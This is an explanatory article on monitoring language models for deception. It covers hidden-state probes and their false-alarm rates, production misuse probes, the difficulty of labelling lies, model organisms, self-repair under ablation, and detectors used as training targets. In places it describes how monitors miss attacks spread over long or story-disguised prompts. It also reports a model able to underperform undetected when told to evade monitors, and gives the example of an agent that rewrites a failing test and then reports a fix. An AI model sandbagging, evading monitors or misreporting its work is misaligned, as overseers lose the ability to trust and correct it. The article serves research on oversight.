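A second check can reduce the alarms to a manageable number. Suppose a monitor that needs more computation, such as a language model that reads the whole transcript, examines only the flagged steps. Suppose also that it confirms 90% of the deceptive steps and 1% of the honest ones. The table shows the result, along with a less favourable case in which the second monitor makes many of the same mistakes as the first and confirms 20% of the flagged honest steps.

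| | Deceptive steps caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 94 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Second check wrongly confirms 1% | 85 | 300 | 22% |
| Second check wrongly confirms 20% | 85 | 6,000 | 1.4% |

The second monitor's false-alarm rate therefore matters far more on steps the probe has flagged than on ordinary steps. A probe and a text monitor might make a good pair because they use different evidence, but if both react to any mention of passwords, for example, the second monitor will remove few of the probe's false alarms. It also can't recover deceptive steps that the probe missed, and here it dismisses nine that the probe caught.

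Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable if they lead only to another check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how Anthropic uses this principle to defend its Claude models against people who try to get harmful information out of them. The first stage, which takes little compute, escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, so it can flag a larger share of traffic without annoying many users. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, a summary from the United Nations University. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the complete system refuses only 0.05% of production traffic. In a million exchanges, that would mean about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals.

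### Who monitors hidden states today

Anthropic and Google DeepMind report using hidden-state probes in production. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, with about 1% extra computation. The probe needs little computation because it reuses hidden states the model has already computed to answer.

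Google DeepMind has built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These tests informed the probes that now run in versions of Gemini available to users. Because the probes read the user's prompt, they can flag a request before the model writes anything.

When the researchers set the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks another model had disguised as part of a story.

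A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change the average. Agents with long histories would pose the same problem. The selected probe, which uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. The probe classifies prompts with clearly high or low scores, and the language model classifies the rest. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the difference is within the margin of error.

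The systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are designed to detect misuse by users, for which the companies can collect or write many labelled examples. They are not evidence that a probe could catch a model deceiving its own developers. Anthropic's work on its Claude Mythos Preview model came closer to testing for that. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the model's system card, lists large-scale monitoring of reinforcement learning transcripts among the uses of interpretability methods.

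OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, describes monitoring the model's actions and written reasoning, and doesn't mention monitoring hidden states. OpenAI reports that it monitors everything the model does within the company, including its chain of thought, and has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside users let the model use tools. Because Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to evade these monitors, OpenAI concludes that it also needs other ways to audit its models.

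## Why might detection fail?

A detector with perfect scores on today's datasets might still miss a capable model that deceives its developers for its own ends. More varied training data can help the detector handle new topics and styles, but it can't provide clear examples of such deception or show how much of a model's computation the detector covers.

### Few clear cases to test on

Testing a detector requires conversations that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have such examples for strategic deception, because the label depends on what the model believes and wants. Observers can usually guess an animal's goal (food, safety, a mate) and infer its beliefs from what it does, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In a plain conversation the model also takes no actions, so if it contradicts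 itself, researchers have only its statements to judge which one it believes.

A model could interpret many test cases as fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a dataset for measuring honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze. MASK would label this answer dishonest, although the model may have treated the exchange as a story for a reader who knew it was fiction.

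Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All except Gemma judged most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have led the models to doubt the prompts, so the results don't prove that a model recognizes a prompt as fictional while answering it.

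Other test cases may involve sincere mistakes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its MASK characters when they told it to stop role-playing, and telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect. Gemini may therefore have believed the original prompt, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. A good detector would not flag the answer, and a researcher who had labelled it as deceptive would count that as a miss.

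Wrong labels can also make a bad detector look good, as when Kumar's probe seemed to detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself.

### Testing for false statements instead

Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. This approach can also help with statements that are true but misleading, because a follow-up question can prompt a lie. For example, if an AI sales assistant describes only a laptop's strengths and someone asks whether it left out anything important, the assistant has to admit the omission or falsely deny it.

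A detector that looks for statements a model believes are false can only work if the model has a belief about the matter. A model could tell users what they want to hear without keeping track of whether it is true. Users could then end up with a false belief even though the model has no contrary belief for the detector to find. Role-play is also a problem, since it isn't clear whether a line of fictional dialogue counts as a false statement.

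Training a model to say or do something doesn't guarantee that it believes the corresponding fact. This is a problem for model organisms, into which researchers train a hidden trait so as to know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One earlier model, trained to treat the user as a woman, still assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

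Cooney and colleagues tested their own organisms on tasks in which the belief should matter without being the topic, such as translating a sentence into a language whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms based on Qwen 3.5 27B behaved as intended in 60% of these cases on average, and those based on the newer Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because some tasks can be answered well without revealing it. The models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

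These checks make the labels more credible, but they are circular, as Cooney and colleagues point out. To show that a model believes something it denies, researchers need a setting where the belief becomes visible, and finding one is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore build verified tests only from lies that they can detect in some setting, which in this case was the chain of thought. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the same organisms and kept only lies that a monitor could detect in the chain of thought, so their much better results have the same limitation. A model that never revealed its belief in any setting would be the hardest to catch, and nobody could verify that it belonged in the test.

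How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". For the weak hope, researchers can often label actions instead of beliefs. They can check whether an agent did a forbidden task and whether the detector raised an alarm. The strong hope requires verifying what the model believes, and Cooney and colleagues consider this hope well out of reach for current methods.

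Agents doing real tasks may provide better test cases. If an agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes and then reports that it fixed the program, its actions are evidence of what it knew. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such behaviour, but warn that it could still be a reflex that training happened to reward. Collecting cases in which models changed their reports depending on what the user knew, without having been told or trained to deceive, would do more to answer the objection than further gains on role-play.

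### Does deception have a mechanism of its own?

Even with perfect labels, researchers might find no single internal pattern that matches them. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) distinguishes two levels of description. Saying that a model deceives explains its behavior through beliefs and goals, while interpretability researchers describe the mechanisms that produce that behavior, such as attention heads and features. A detector that reads hidden states has to connect the two levels.

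Many chat models have a "refusal direction" in their hidden states, and a strong value in that direction reliably makes them refuse a request. Angelou and Smith doubt that we can assume deception works as simply. It may be a combination of simpler states, such as a model of the listener and a long-term goal, each with its own mechanism. An AI model may also represent the same fact in several ways depending on the question's wording.

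Detection would be hardest if a regular pattern of behaviour had no internal variable of its own. For example, a chess program that searches through many sequences of moves might often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could notice the habit and prepare for it, but the program needn't contain anything that represents a discovered attack, because each one can result separately from the search. Angelou and Smith compare looking for such a variable to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the university is, as if it were something separate from them.

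We don't know which of these descriptions fits deception in language models. The evidence so far suggests partial overlap, since the directions for instructed and spontaneous invention are similar in some ways but differ a lot. The success of large probes trained on varied data doesn't settle the question, because a probe with millions of weights could learn one shared signature of deception, or dozens of separate ones and miss any kind that wasn't in its training data.

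A detector can be useful without a general theory of deception, because a supervised probe can be trained on examples of a behaviour without an account of how beliefs arise from attention heads. Researchers can also look for parts of deception separately, such as representing what a user knows or whether the model is being tested. Models often do both, so researchers can collect examples without waiting for a model to scheme. These abilities also have innocent uses, so detecting any one of them would not be enough to conclude that a model is deceiving anyone.

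A detector that covers only some mechanisms is much better at raising suspicion of a hidden goal than at ruling one out. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and a detector catches 94% of the cases it covers, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The table compares a detector that covers every mechanism with one that covers only half of them and never raises an alarm for the other half.

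| Coverage | Chance of a hidden goal after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every mechanism | 78% | 0.7% |
| Half of the mechanisms | 64% | 5.7% |

If a detector's coverage is halved, an alarm is still strong evidence of deception, but the absence of an alarm is about eight times weaker as evidence of honesty. Developers who don't know a detector's coverage can therefore act on its alarms with some confidence, but they shouldn't treat a lack of alarms as proof of honesty.

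Researchers could learn more about a probe's coverage by leaving entire kinds of deception out of its training data and testing it on those. They could also check whether suppressing one set of features reduces bluffing, omission and invented results without impairing performance on honest tasks. If it reduced all three, a shared mechanism would be more likely. If each kind needed a different intervention, developers would probably need several detectors.

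### Other parts can hide the effect of a removal

Researchers often test whether a component matters by removing it, but this can be misleading because the rest of the model responds to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a language model with 7 billion weights. When the researchers disrupted one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer and made up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. This happened even though the model had not been trained with parts randomly switched off, a method that might have encouraged it to develop spare capacity.

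*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how some attention heads in GPT-2 small compensate when others are removed. The model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads contribute most to producing the right name. In the intact model, the right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

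Suppose auditors remove a few attention heads that they suspect help a model lie, and the model keeps lying. They might conclude that the heads were irrelevant, even if the heads had helped produce the lie and other components took over after the removal. A removal that stops the lie is therefore much more informative than one that changes nothing, provided the model otherwise still works normally.

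Gong and colleagues' method looks for the heads that compensate. It measures the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them:

growth = effect with the main heads removed − effect with the main heads in place

A backup head should have a small effect in the intact model and a large one once the main heads are removed. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Adding the heads found this way to the known circuit reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. By that measure, one of the best-studied circuits in a small model is still incomplete.

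The method also requires researchers to know the main heads already. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than guessing. For a lie in a new model, nobody would know the main heads in advance, and trying every set of three quickly becomes impractical as models grow. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and about 487,000 such sets, while Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and about 178 million.

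### Backups or counterweights?

Removing a component can have a small effect even when no backup switches on to replace it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a simple way this can happen. Suppose an early component adds 10 points to a word's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 7, for a combined effect of 3. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting. The score falls by only 3, even though the removed component had been contributing 10.

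Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair more generally. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, they identified one or two core neurons (single units of an MLP) with a strong influence on the verdict, and varied the strength of the true-or-false signal in them. Calling this strength λ, they describe the contribution of a later component as

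contribution = b + γλ

where b and γ are fixed for that component and type of statement. In the normal model λ is 1. At 0 the core neurons carry no information about the verdict, and at −1 they carry the signal for the opposite verdict. If b is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 after the signal disappears. It first opposes the right verdict and then supports it, so it looks like a backup that has just switched on, although b and γ are the same as before. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

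A backup that switches on should contribute about the same amount until the signal becomes weak and then jump, while a counterweight's contribution should change steadily. Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name task, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed a straight line, and all seven heads were counterweights.

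These results make sudden switching less plausible for most of the components Ahmad and colleagues tested, but don't rule it out elsewhere. The researchers chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and the verdict task is much simpler than sustained deception. Other smooth curves could fit the same points.

Whether a component is a dormant backup or a counterweight affects how auditors can find it. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component if researchers measure components only one at a time in the intact model. A counterweight is already active in the intact model, and Ahmad and colleagues found that the model's weights gave a rough indication of how strongly it would respond, so auditors might find counterweights before removing anything. Experiments that gradually vary the signal, using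 components known to produce an unprompted lie, would show whether auditors face a backup or a counterweight.

### Detectors as training targets

Kumar notes, citing earlier research, that a deception detector may stop tracking deception if developers use it as a training target. Developers should therefore keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking. They also can't keep retraining a model until a reserved detector stops raising alarms, because that would make the detector a training target too. Kumar adds that researchers have yet to test whether a newly trained detector could still recover the signal after an earlier one had failed.

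### Who can look, and how much they can see

Outside auditors who can use a model only through a company's ordinary interface see its answers but not its hidden states, so they can't run a probe, block attention or trace a circuit. Cooney and colleagues tested prompted lying on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, all openly available. Detection generally improved with more capable models, but the experiment couldn't show whether this holds for closed ones.

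Auditors can instead question a model and compare the probabilities of its possible answers, if the interface provides them. This worked about as well as the best probes at detecting several hidden goals. A company could also run an auditor's probe and return the scores, but the auditor would need a way to verify that the company had used the right model and reported every result.

Access to a model's hidden states may not by itself improve an audit. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in which methods that read a model's internals did not improve an AI auditing agent's performance. To test whether this also applies to newer probes and human auditors, researchers could give auditors the same models with and without access to hidden states and compare how many hidden goals they find.

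The compute required is a weaker objection to probes than to most other methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that text monitors take orders of magnitude more compute to run. Using a probe to investigate an incident afterwards is less convenient, because it requires either saved hidden states or running the model again on the same text. For a model whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, saving six layers for 100,000 tokens would take about 4.9 gigabytes, while the text itself would take less than a megabyte.

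Circuit tracing is more demanding and covers only part of a computation. Anthropic's researchers found features for a planned rhyme in about half the poems they examined. Ahmad and colleagues give a more precise figure for one simple task. They replaced the signal in the core neurons with the signal from a matching statement of the opposite kind, so that a true statement received the signal from a false one. The margin in favour of the right verdict fell by between 52.7% and 56.6%, depending on the model. They attribute this share of the effect to one or two neurons.

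That share depends on the scale. If researchers replaced the entire computation this way, the model would give the opposite verdict with equal confidence, so the margin would fall by 200%. The core neurons account for only 26% to 28% of that maximum. Counterweights may hide some of their influence, and the rest of the verdict may depend on other routes. The figure also applies only to a one-word judgement about a simple statement, and a model that kept up a false story through hours of work would have to make many more decisions.
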